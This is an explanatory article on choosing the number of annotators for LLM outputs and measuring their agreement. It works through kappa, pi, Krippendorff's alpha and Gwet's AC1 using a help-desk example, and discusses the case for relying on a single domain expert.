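# How Many Annotators Should Label LLM Outputs, and What Their Agreement Shows

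## What it means to label an LLM output, and what the number of annotators changes

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that write text in reply to a request. Much of what they write, such as an apology to a customer whose parcel went missing, has no single correct version, so companies and researchers pay people to judge it. An item is the thing being judged, which can be a single reply, a pair of replies to the same request, or a whole document. An annotator, or rater, is a person who judges items, and a label is one annotator's judgement of one item. Whoever pays for the labels has to decide how many annotators should judge each item and what to do when they disagree.

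### What annotators decide

The simplest label is pass or fail, and hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, recommends starting there. The guide argues that on a scale from 1 to 5, people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and pick middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and that detecting a difference takes a larger sample. A team that wants finer detail can split the question, for example by checking whether each of five expected facts appears instead of scoring factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

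Scales are still common. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training models, contains scores from 0 to 4 on several attributes of each reply, including helpfulness. A scale does preserve the size of a disagreement. Scores of 0 and 4 are a serious conflict, while scores of 3 and 4 are hardly one. With pass/fail labels, two annotators who differ only slightly over a borderline reply can give it opposite labels.

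A third format is a preference between two replies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave annotators six options, from the first reply being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie. A seventh option covered cases where neither reply was valid, and annotators justified each choice in a sentence or two. A preference doesn't show how good either reply is, since the better one may still be useless. Scores can therefore be turned into preferences, but not the other way round. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) converted the HelpSteer2 scores by subtracting one reply's score from the other's, counting a difference of one as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

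Annotators can also answer yes or no on each criterion in a rubric, a list of things a good output must contain or do. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work such as reading blueprints and producing a report, has an average of 71 criteria per task. The item here is one criterion applied to one document, so one expert can produce dozens of labels from a single document.

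The grading format affects how much room annotators have to disagree. When Singh and colleagues had three experts grade the same documents criterion by criterion, pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. In *GDPval* (2025), another benchmark of professional work, experts compared whole documents and agreed 71% of the time. The tasks also differed, so the format doesn't explain the whole gap, but checking a document against an expected figure leaves much less room for disagreement than judging which report is better.

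### What the labels are for

A product team uses labels to find out what to fix. In one of hamel.dev's examples, a support agent (an LLM that deals with customers) tells someone that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link. The reviewer should write this down even if the software can't fetch the link, because the customer is worse off either way. Reviewers also discover what they want as they read. For example, an agent may escalate every refund to a human, as the policy requires, and the reviewer may see how frustrating this is for the customer only after reading several conversations. A team using labels this way needs a reviewer who will notice such problems and can explain them to the people who build the product.

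A second use is training a reward model, a model that assigns a number to a reply as an estimate of how much people would like it. Developers fit the reward model to human labels and then adjust the LLM so that its replies earn higher numbers. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, which Zhang and colleagues describe, replies A and B receive the numbers *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, and the probability that a person prefers A is

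P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until the probabilities best fit the labels. A consistent quirk in the labels can therefore end up in the LLM's behaviour, where no annotator will see it item by item.

Researchers also use labels to compare two models. For GDPval, experts in the relevant occupation ranked documents without knowing who or what had produced them, and the researchers used these rankings to calculate a win rate. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Such a comparison can still identify the better model when many labels are wrong, because errors that fall evenly on both models tend to shrink the measured gap between them without reversing it. But errors that favour one model, for instance because the annotators are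 impressed by length, can reverse it.

Finally, developers use human labels to validate an automated judge, a language model that labels the outputs of language models. A judge is faster and cheaper than people, and developers check it by comparing its labels with human ones. Singh and colleagues did this with documents from 50 tasks. Three experts graded each document without knowing which model had written it. The advice for product teams on hamel.dev is to have a trusted expert label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure the judge has to catch. In these comparisons the human label is the gold label, which means it counts as correct. If it is wrong, the judge loses a point for labeling the item correctly and gains one for making the same mistake as the human.

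### One hundred help-desk replies

Suppose a shop uses an LLM to answer customers' emails. Two annotators, A and B, each read the same 100 replies and mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| A rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The counts come from Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey article, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. There, the counts describe how two people sorted utterances into statements and requests for information.

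A and B give the same label to 70 replies. Whether that is a lot depends on how often they would have matched by chance, which chance-corrected measures of agreement try to remove. The shop's manager will probably want to know what share of the replies is acceptable, and the same 200 labels give four answers. The share is 70% by A's labels, 60% by B's, 50% if both annotators must accept a reply, and 80% if one is enough. If the shop had hired only A, it would have had one figure and no sign that anyone might disagree with it. Hiring B shows where the two disagree but doesn't settle which label to use, because two people who differ have no majority.

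### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is the degree to which repeating the labelling would give the same result. If the shop brings in a different pair of annotators and most of the labels change, the first labels were unreliable. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture the intended quality. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because when annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not fit the material. But they warn that good agreement cannot guarantee validity, because two observers may share a prejudice.

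Suppose one of the 50 replies that A and B both accept tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat. The shop cut the period to 30 days last month, but neither annotator has heard, so they agree on the wrong label. A third annotator who learned the job from the same old handbook would make the same mistake. Checking the reply against the current policy would expose the error.

Majority voting improves a label when most annotators are right about the item, but makes it worse when most are wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers to judge postconditions, which are statements of what must be true after a piece of code runs. Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. For one function, just 10% of participants spotted that the postcondition was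 wrong. If that rate held for programmers in general, two chosen at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), nearly always on the wrong answer. A majority vote would be right 2.8% of the time with three programmers and 0.9% with five.

Language models can show the same pattern when they do the labelling. In *NepPlural* (2026), human annotators and several LLMs sorted comments about Nepali migration by the persona each comment expressed. When the models labelled one comment at a time, they agreed with each other more than native speakers did. But they matched the human gold labels poorly, because they kept assigning a persona to comments where people saw none.

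Validity also depends on what the labels are supposed to measure, which someone has to decide first. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long dealt with, and that the concept should be debated as rigorously as the instrument. "Acceptable" might mean accurate, polite, or unlikely to cost the shop money, and labels that are valid for one of these may be poor evidence about another. When the labels record preferences, there may be no correct answer, but one can still ask whether the annotators prefer what the eventual users would prefer. Annotators who agree perfectly may still be unrepresentative of those users.

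### Where the disagreement comes from

Four broad reasons could explain why A and B differ on 30 replies. One of them may have made a mistake, such as misreading the email or pressing the wrong key. The instructions may be vague, so that neither knows whether a correct reply with no greeting is acceptable. The item may be ambiguous, as when a customer writes "cancel it" with two orders open and the LLM cancels the later one. Or A and B may understand everything the same way but have different standards or values, so that A finds a blunt refusal honest and B finds it rude.

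Published taxonomies classify the causes of disagreement in slightly different ways. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) reviews several, which list causes such as annotator error, an imprecise annotation scheme, ambiguous text and personal opinion. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, sorts the causes into data, task and annotator factors and notes that these interact. An ambiguous text, for example, may divide annotators by background. The survey counts both errors and preferences as annotator factors, but the distinction matters when deciding how many annotators to hire, because a majority vote that removes mistakes can also remove opinions that some customers may share.

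### Items, annotators and the budget

A labelling job has N items, each labelled by K annotators, so the buyer pays for N × K labels. In the help-desk case, N is 100 and K is 2, which makes 200 labels. Those 200 labels could instead have covered 200 replies once each, 40 replies five times each, or 20 replies ten times each.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares the choice to judging a restaurant by asking either 1,000 people to try one meal each or 20 people to try the same 50 meals. Both plans produce 1,000 opinions, but the first gives a broad impression of the kitchen, while the second reveals more about particular dishes. In the shop's case, a larger N reduces the risk of an unrepresentative sample of replies, and a larger K reduces the risk of an unrepresentative sample of annotators. When K is 1, the labels can't show which replies annotators would disagree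 about.

N × K is only a rough guide to cost, since it treats items as free. They nearly are for a busy help desk, where replies accumulate anyway and labelling is the main expense. For MKA, an expert spent between three and eight hours on each task, collecting the files, solving the problem and writing the rubric. Getting another opinion on an existing item avoids that work, which favours a higher K than one would choose from N × K alone.

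Practitioners and researchers have given four answers to the question of how to choose K:

- One domain expert should set the standard and do the judging, at least in most small and medium-sized companies, according to hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025).
- Three to five annotators should label each item, and the buyer should merge their labels into one combined label, as Wang and colleagues did for the data behind their reward models.
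- Each item should get a single label, so that the budget covers as many items as possible, which Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, proved is best under broad conditions for picking the better of two binary classifiers (programs that sort items into two categories) when the budget is large enough.
- More than ten annotators should label each item, because Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found in simulations that the smallest budgets able to separate two models reliably almost always had K above 10.

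## How agreement between annotators is measured

Annotators A and B gave the same label to 70 of the 100 help-desk replies, so their observed agreement is 0.70. They would have matched on some replies even if they had labeled them at random. Two people choosing between two labels by coin toss would match on half the replies on average, and two people choosing evenly at random among three labels would match on a third. If each person accepted a random 95% of replies and rejected the rest, they would match on 90.5% on average (0.95² + 0.05²).

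The best-known coefficients that correct for chance share one form:

coefficient = (*A*<sub>o</sub> − *A*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *A*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *A*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The analyst can't observe *A*<sub>e</sub> directly and has to assume how A and B would label at random.

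The annotators also have to work separately. If they discuss the hard replies first, the coefficient partly reflects one annotator persuading the others. Artstein and Poesio cite a related warning from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff that experts who have worked together for years may agree because they know the project's aims, while a new team with the same written instructions might not.

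### Three models of chance

The coefficient S, from 1954, treats every category as equally likely. With two categories, chance agreement is 0.5, so S for the help desk is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A drawback of S is that it depends on how many categories the form offers, even if some are never used. If the shop added "partly acceptable" and "not sure" to the form and neither annotator used them, chance agreement would drop to 0.25 and S would rise to 0.60 with the same labels.

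Scott's pi, from 1955, corrects for chance agreement using the category frequencies in both annotators' pooled labels. A accepted 70 of 100 replies and B accepted 60, so 130 of the 200 labels, or 65%, are "acceptable". Two labels drawn at random at those frequencies would match with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. The observed agreement is 0.70, so pi is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.341.

Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies. If A accepts 70% of replies at random and B accepts 60%, both accept with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and both reject with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so expected agreement is 0.54. With observed agreement of 0.70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.348. By either pi or kappa, A and B's agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

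Pi and kappa differ noticeably when one annotator is much stricter than the other. Suppose A accepts 90 of 100 replies and B accepts only 40, all of them among A's 90. They agree on 50 replies. Pi is −0.10 because two annotators drawing from the same pool of labels would agree on about 55 replies by chance. Kappa is 0.14 because it is calculated from each annotator's own acceptance rate, which puts chance agreement at only 42 replies.

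Artstein and Poesio think the choice should depend on what the buyer wants to know. Someone who wants to know whether other annotators would reproduce the labels should use pi or a similar coefficient, because the next annotator might be lenient or strict, and kappa hides part of the resulting disagreement. Kappa is more informative about the items on which these particular annotators agree. If a stock analyst who usually says "buy" and one who usually says "sell" both recommend the same share, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two optimists. In practice the choice rarely matters much. The two coefficients differ by 0.007 for the help desk, and the gap tends to shrink as annotators are added. In a study with 18 annotators, Artstein and Poesio found no difference before the third decimal place.

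### Ordered scales, larger groups and missing labels

Pi and kappa count every disagreement equally, which loses information when the categories have an order. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) uses an example in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, classified 149 Winnipeg patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

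| New Orleans ↓ / Winnipeg → | Certain | Probable | Possible | Doubtful or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 38 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Probable | 33 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Possible | 10 | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| Doubtful or no | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The neurologists chose the same class for only 64 of the 149 patients (43%), and their kappa was 0.21. But 64 of their 85 disagreements were between neighbouring classes, and only four were between the two ends of the scale.

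Weighted kappa, which Cohen published in 1968, takes into account how serious each disagreement is. The analyst gives each pair of categories a penalty, from 0 for a match to 1 for the most serious disagreement. The coefficient is 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>, where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the average penalty observed and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average penalty expected by chance. If the penalties rise evenly with the distance between categories (1/3, 2/3, 1), the neurologists' average penalty is 0.246 against an expected 0.397, and weighted kappa is 0.38. If the analyst squares the penalties (1/9, 4/9, 1), near misses count for less and weighted kappa is 0.52.

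The same diagnoses therefore give a kappa of 0.21, 0.38 or 0.52, depending on how disagreements are weighted. All three are valid, but a weighted kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the weights. The weights should reflect how the labels will be used. If the shop sends every reply scored below 3 to a human, a disagreement between 2 and 3 matters more than one between 3 and 4, but evenly spaced penalties count both the same.

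When more than two annotators label an item, some may agree while others don't, so Fleiss's coefficient (1971) scores each item by the share of annotator pairs that match. Three annotators make three pairs. If all three agree, the item scores 1. If they split two to one, only one pair matches and the item scores 1/3. With five annotators, a four-to-one split scores 0.6 and a three-to-two split scores 0.4. The average score over all items is the observed agreement, *A*<sub>o</sub>, and the agreement expected by chance, *A*<sub>e</sub>, is calculated from the pooled label frequencies, as in Scott's pi. Most software calls the result Fleiss's kappa, although it generalises pi. Different annotators can label different items, but every item needs the same number of labels.

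Real labelling jobs often fail to meet that last condition, because people fall ill or skip items. Krippendorff's alpha can still be calculated when labels are missing. *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives its general form in terms of disagreement, 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>. The small example below has three annotators and five replies.

| Reply | A | B | C |
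|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 | accept | reject | – |
| 3 | – | reject | reject |
| 4 | accept | – | accept |
| 5 | accept | – | – |

Reply 5 has only one label and nothing to compare it with, so the calculation excludes it, leaving nine labels. Each reply counts in proportion to its number of labels. Only reply 2 has any disagreement, and it has two of the nine labels, so *D*<sub>o</sub> is 2/9, or 0.22. Six of the nine labels are "accept" and three are "reject". Two labels drawn at random from the nine would differ half the time, so *D*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5. Alpha is 1 − 0.22/0.5, or about 0.56.

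For unordered categories with no missing labels, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss's coefficient, differing only by a small correction for sample size. In the help-desk case, alpha is 0.344 and pi is 0.341. For ordered or numerical labels, the analyst supplies a distance between labels, much like the penalties in weighted kappa. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure because it works with any number of observers, any level of measurement, and missing data. However, Artstein and Poesio note that different distances give different values for the same labels, and that some kinds of label have no natural distance.

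The intraclass correlation measures agreement on numerical scores, such as an average over several questions or a rating from 0 to 100. It is the share of the scores' total variance that comes from differences between the items. If real differences between replies contribute a variance of 0.6, and differences between annotators scoring the same reply contribute 0.4, the intraclass correlation is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. Landis and Koch describe kappa as the direct analogue of this measure for categories.

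The intraclass correlation has several versions, and the choice matters if B always scores one point below A. Some versions ignore this constant gap, which is fine for ranking replies, while others count it as disagreement, which is right if the shop uses a fixed cutoff score. Other versions measure the reliability of several annotators' average score, which is more reliable than one person's score.

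| Coefficient | Kind of label | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, including pass/fail | The same two throughout |
| Scott's pi | Unordered categories | Two, standing in for a larger pool |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | The same two throughout |
| Fleiss's coefficient | Unordered categories | Any fixed number per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any kind with a sensible distance | Any number, with gaps |
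| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more |

### When nearly every reply is acceptable

Suppose the shop's LLM improves. A and B label 100 new replies, each accepts 95, and they agree on 90. Expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Kappa has fallen from 0.35 to −0.05, slightly worse than chance, even though agreement has risen from 70% to 90%.

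The counts make this result, which many statisticians call a paradox, less puzzling. If each annotator rejected five replies and the two disagreed about ten, each accepted all five that the other rejected. If the shop hired them to find bad replies, it has no evidence that they share any idea of what makes a reply bad.

The next table keeps agreement at 90% and changes only how many replies each annotator accepts. The last column gives AC1, an alternative coefficient from the statistician Kilem Gwet.

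| Replies each annotator accepts | Replies both reject | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70 of 100 | 25 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 90 of 100 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 95 of 100 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in a language-model paper, *Gold vs. Translation*. To find out which questions in Nordic and Baltic tests depend on local knowledge, they had three professional annotators in each of five languages mark 100 questions as culturally sensitive or neutral. The Danish questions came from citizenship and residence exams, and unsurprisingly 277 of the 300 Danish labels were "sensitive".

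All three annotators agreed on 84 of the Danish questions. On the other 16, only one of the three pairs of annotators agreed, so average pairwise agreement was 0.84 + 0.16/3, or 0.89. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from the pooled label frequencies, was 0.923² + 0.077², or about 0.86. Fleiss' kappa is therefore only 0.25, while AC1 is 0.88.

Thellmann and colleagues present this as an effect of prevalence, meaning how common one category is. Their counts imply that all three annotators called two of the questions neutral, two annotators did so for one question, and only one annotator did so for each of another 15. When one annotator called a question neutral, another would agree only about 30% of the time. Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that when one category is rare, kappa comes close to the chance that a second annotator confirms a rare label. So 0.89 is a fair description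 for the claim that the Danish exam is mostly about Denmark, but the 0.25 would be a concern for anyone who wanted to pick out the neutral questions.

### Whether AC1 should replace kappa

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that pi and kappa misjudge chance. In Gwet's account, agreement happens by chance only when at least one annotator is guessing, and annotators guess on some items, not on all of them. When somebody guesses between two categories, the labels match half the time. What remains is to estimate how often this happens. Gwet approximated it as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pooled share of one category. This equals 1 when the labels split evenly, and falls to 0 when everybody always picks the same category. Half of it is the expected agreement:

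*A*<sub>e</sub> = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For the shop's second batch, *p* is 0.95 and *A*<sub>e</sub> is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article on kappa and its paradox, contains the version of AC1 for more than two categories and notes that the chance term *A*<sub>e</sub> can't exceed 0.5. The chance term in kappa can approach 1.

One argument for AC1 is that kappa can fall sharply when bad replies become rare, even if the annotators' skill stays the same. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of good replies and 95% of bad replies correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 90.5% of replies whatever the mix. Kappa is 0.81 if half the replies are bad, 0.45 if 5% are bad, and 0.14 if 1% are bad. AC1 is 0.81 in the first case and 0.89 in the other two. The annotators are equally accurate in all three cases, so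 a coefficient meant to describe them arguably shouldn't fall this far because the LLM got better. Kappa's dependence on the mix also makes it hard to compare across datasets, since a low value may come from poor annotators or from a dataset with few bad replies.

But the annotators' rejections have become less trustworthy. When five replies in 100 are bad, an annotator who is right 95% of the time rejects about 4.75 of the bad replies and about 4.75 of the good ones, so half of the rejections are wrong. Artstein and Poesio defend low kappas because reliability implies that annotators can tell the categories apart. On skewed data, annotators who give almost everything the same label will often agree and often be right without showing that they can do this.

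Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, add a more basic objection. If two annotators accept replies independently at the same rate *p*, the probability that they disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is Gwet's chance term. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a result, for a fixed level of agreement, AC1 rises as the labels become more skewed, when a correction for chance should make it fall.

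Kappa and AC1 can differ widely on the same labels. In one of Vach and Gerke's examples, two annotators each label 90% of items positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Similarly, two annotators who each accept a random 95% of replies without reading them will agree on about 90.5%, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90.

Gwet also showed that AC1 is a less biased estimate of true reliability than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that this is unsurprising, because Gwet defined true reliability within the same model of guessing that produced AC1. Gwet's opening example also weakens the case for AC1. Two raters agree on 118 of 125 people, or 94.4%, yet pi is −0.03, which Gwet calls the opposite of what intuition suggests. But the raters never agreed on who belonged in the rare category, since each of the seven people placed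 there was put there by only one rater.

On balance, AC1 does not work as a replacement for kappa. It addresses a real weakness of kappa, which depends on the composition of the sample as well as the annotators' skill, but it does so by assigning high scores to annotators who may be unable to spot the rare category. This makes it unsuitable when the purpose is to find that category, as with bad replies or safety failures. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role alongside kappa.

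Some people who evaluate LLMs report AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, instead of Krippendorff's alpha. Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Factual QA*, where three people rated each of 240 question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5. They reasoned that alpha can mislead when ratings are skewed, as they often are for AI systems. However, the AC2 figures alone don't show how well the raters agreed about the weak answers.

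### Where the cut-offs come from

The most familiar scale for judging kappa is from Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. On this scale, A and B's kappa of 0.348 is fair agreement.

Landis and Koch did not derive the divisions in their scale. They called them "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for discussing their one example, the multiple sclerosis diagnoses, and they introduced the labels to keep their vocabulary consistent. The article does not connect "substantial" to the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, let alone to the quality of an LLM's output. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes, prints the scale beside a later version by Altman, which replaces "substantial" with "good", and says that what counts as good agreement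 depends on how the assessment will be used.

Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. In 1980 he suggested that content analysts, who draw conclusions from coded texts, look for reliability above 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. According to Artstein and Poesio, these numbers reached language technology through an influential 1996 article by Jean Carletta, and researchers spent the next decade trying to get above 0.8 or, failing that, 0.67. Carletta stated the thresholds more firmly than Krippendorff, whose lower boundary was "highly tentative and cautious". By 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

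These numbers were based on caution and experience. A content analyst's published claim about a set of texts fails if another team would have coded them differently. Artstein and Poesio report that in their own projects only values above 0.8 went with annotation of reasonable quality, and they suggest 0.8 for anyone who insists on a threshold. But they call deciding what is adequate "little more than a black art" and doubt that one cut-off can suit every purpose, noting that researchers have built useful collections of labelled discourse with agreement around 0.7.

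Which disagreements matter can depend on what the labels are for. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, published in 2008, in which programs learned from imperfect labels. The programs could learn well from very unreliable labels if the errors were random, but badly from quite reliable labels if the errors followed a pattern, because they learned the pattern too. A reward model trained on labels with a kappa of 0.5 might therefore be better than one trained on labels with a kappa of 0.8, if the second group of annotators all favor long replies. Kappa doesn't distinguish random errors from patterned ones.

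A fixed kappa cut-off requires higher raw agreement when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each accept half the replies, they must agree on 90% of them to reach a kappa of 0.80. If each accepts 95%, they must agree on 98.1%.

Changing the coefficient while keeping the cut-off causes the opposite problem. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a 2013 study of personality diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, calculated both coefficients from the same ratings. For one pair of raters judging schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 (moderate on the Landis and Koch scale) and AC1 was 0.757 (substantial). Vach and Gerke object in particular to applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, since AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa and Landis and Koch wrote the labels for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological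 studies* contains the same warning.

### How precise a kappa is

A kappa from 100 replies is an estimate, and another 100 replies from the same help desk would give a different one. Cohen's original article included an approximate standard error, which treats expected agreement as if it were known exactly:

SE = √[ *A*<sub>o</sub>(1 − *A*<sub>o</sub>) / (*N*(1 − *A*<sub>e</sub>)²) ]

The standard error of kappa for A and B is √[0.70 × 0.30 / (100 × 0.46²)], or about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.15 to 0.54. That range runs from slight to moderate agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, so the shop can't be sure which label applies.

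The interval excludes 0, which shows that A and B agree more than they would by chance. Cohen considered that trivial, since one expects far more of any measurement. The shop needs a narrow interval to see what matters, which is how far the annotators fall short of perfect agreement.

Narrowing the interval takes many more labels, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. For a margin of ±0.1, the shop would need about 380 replies with two labels each, or 760 labels. A margin of ±0.05 would take about 1,500 replies. With 50 replies, the interval would run from 0.07 to 0.62. If a team measures agreement on a few dozen items and kappa rises from 0.45 to 0.55 after the instructions are rewritten, the team probably can't tell whether the rewrite made a difference.

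Measuring agreement does not require two labels on every item. Artstein and Poesio describe a common practice in language research, where several people label a small subset to measure agreement and only one person labels each remaining item. The subset has to be large enough to give the required precision and similar to the rest of the items.

Skew increases the standard error, because 1 − *A*<sub>e</sub> is in the denominator. In the second batch, where both annotators accept 95% of replies, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.32, and a margin of ±0.1 would require about 3,800 replies. The formula is also unreliable with so few rejections. Thellmann and colleagues used a bootstrap instead. They drew 100 questions at random from their 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the coefficient. They did this 5,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results, which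 was −0.05 to 0.51 for the Danish questions. Krippendorff recommends the same method for alpha, whose sampling distribution he regards as unknown.

Artstein and Poesio also report his rule for sample size, which is that each category should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance alone. In the original help-desk data, where 35% of labels are rejections, about 41 replies would be enough. If each annotator rejects only 5%, both will reject the same reply by chance once in 400, so the shop needs 2,000 replies. It can use a smaller sample if it adds replies that customers complained about, since more of those will be bad. But the kappa will then describe the enriched sample, and will usually be higher than the kappa for an ordinary day's replies.

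## One domain expert who sets the standard

Hamel Husain, a consultant who writes hamel.dev and has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator". This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, or the customer service director for the shop's help desk. The expert can take advice from colleagues but makes the final decision on what counts as a good reply.

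### Quality as a decision about the product

Whether a reply is acceptable depends partly on what the shop wants its product to do. Suppose a customer asks for a refund two days after the deadline. The LLM could refuse politely, offer store credit or pass the customer to a human, and annotators can't tell which is correct just by reading carefully. If three annotators vote, the shop gets a refund policy that nobody with authority chose. The next late refund request may also get a different verdict, because the majority can change from one reply to the next even when each annotator is consistent.

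Hamel Husain writes in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev) that a company usually has one person, or perhaps two, whose judgement is crucial to the product. He asks this expert to pass or fail each output and to write a critique that a new employee could understand, which forces the expert to put unspoken expectations into words. Experts who have shaped the product this way are also more likely to approve of it. Husain warns developers against acting as the expert themselves or choosing someone convenient, such as their boss, though a founder may be the right person in a small company.

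One expert can also repeat the work often. Hamel.dev suggests spending 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, which would be hard to arrange with a panel.

A single standard also gives an automated judge a consistent target. Husain helped the software company Honeycomb build a judge for a feature that turns plain-English requests into database queries. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time. No judge could agree that often with both A and B from the help desk, because they agree with each other on only 70% of pass/fail labels. Two people who each agree with the same judge on 90% of those labels must agree with each other on at least 80%.

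Husain adds that if a team feels it needs five experts to judge a single interaction, its product may be too broad. The guide's example is a chatbot that promises to do anything the user wants. This warning is useful but doesn't cover every case. A question about heart medication may need both a cardiologist and a pharmacist, even if the product is narrow, and experts within one field can disagree too.

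Husain allows exceptions for larger organisations and for companies that work across several domains, such as a multinational serving different cultures. These organisations may need several annotators, who should measure their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. Even then, Husain thinks one expert is often enough.

The advice to use one domain expert rests on consulting experience, not on a comparison between teams with one annotator and teams with several. *Build an expert judge*, part of Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, similarly recommends 30 labels from a domain expert over 300 from non-experts. This supports choosing experts as annotators, but not using only one.

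### Criteria that change during grading

People often work out what they want from an LLM while grading its outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift after watching nine practitioners evaluate an LLM. The LLM had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Participants marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria, and the researchers' tool, EvalGen, used the marks to select automated checks. Participants had up to 40 minutes with the tool and thought aloud as they worked.

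Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which some entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Adding criteria looks like learning, but relaxing the proper-noun rule is harder to assess because it moved the standard towards what the model happened to produce.

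Several participants changed earlier grades, but one participant twice failed an output just to stay consistent with previous grades. Shankar and colleagues compare the process to teachers updating a grading rubric as they discover common mistakes. They doubt that more time would settle the criteria permanently, since a new prompt or model brings new kinds of output.

Later tools take this into account. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps users derive scoring rules from the outputs by looking for what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest.

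Changes to the labeling standard may be easier for one expert to manage than for a panel. Suppose the shop's expert decides after 60 replies that an apology must come with a remedy. The expert rereads the 60 replies and corrects the labels, while a panel of three would have to agree on the new rule and then review 180 labels. If the three each changed their standards privately instead, their labels would start to differ, and the disagreement could look like carelessness.

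An expert working alone could apply an ambiguous rule for months without realising that a colleague would read it differently. In the EvalGen study, all the participants had a criterion against entities with hashtags. One took it to mean that the LLM should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which fitted only the second reading.

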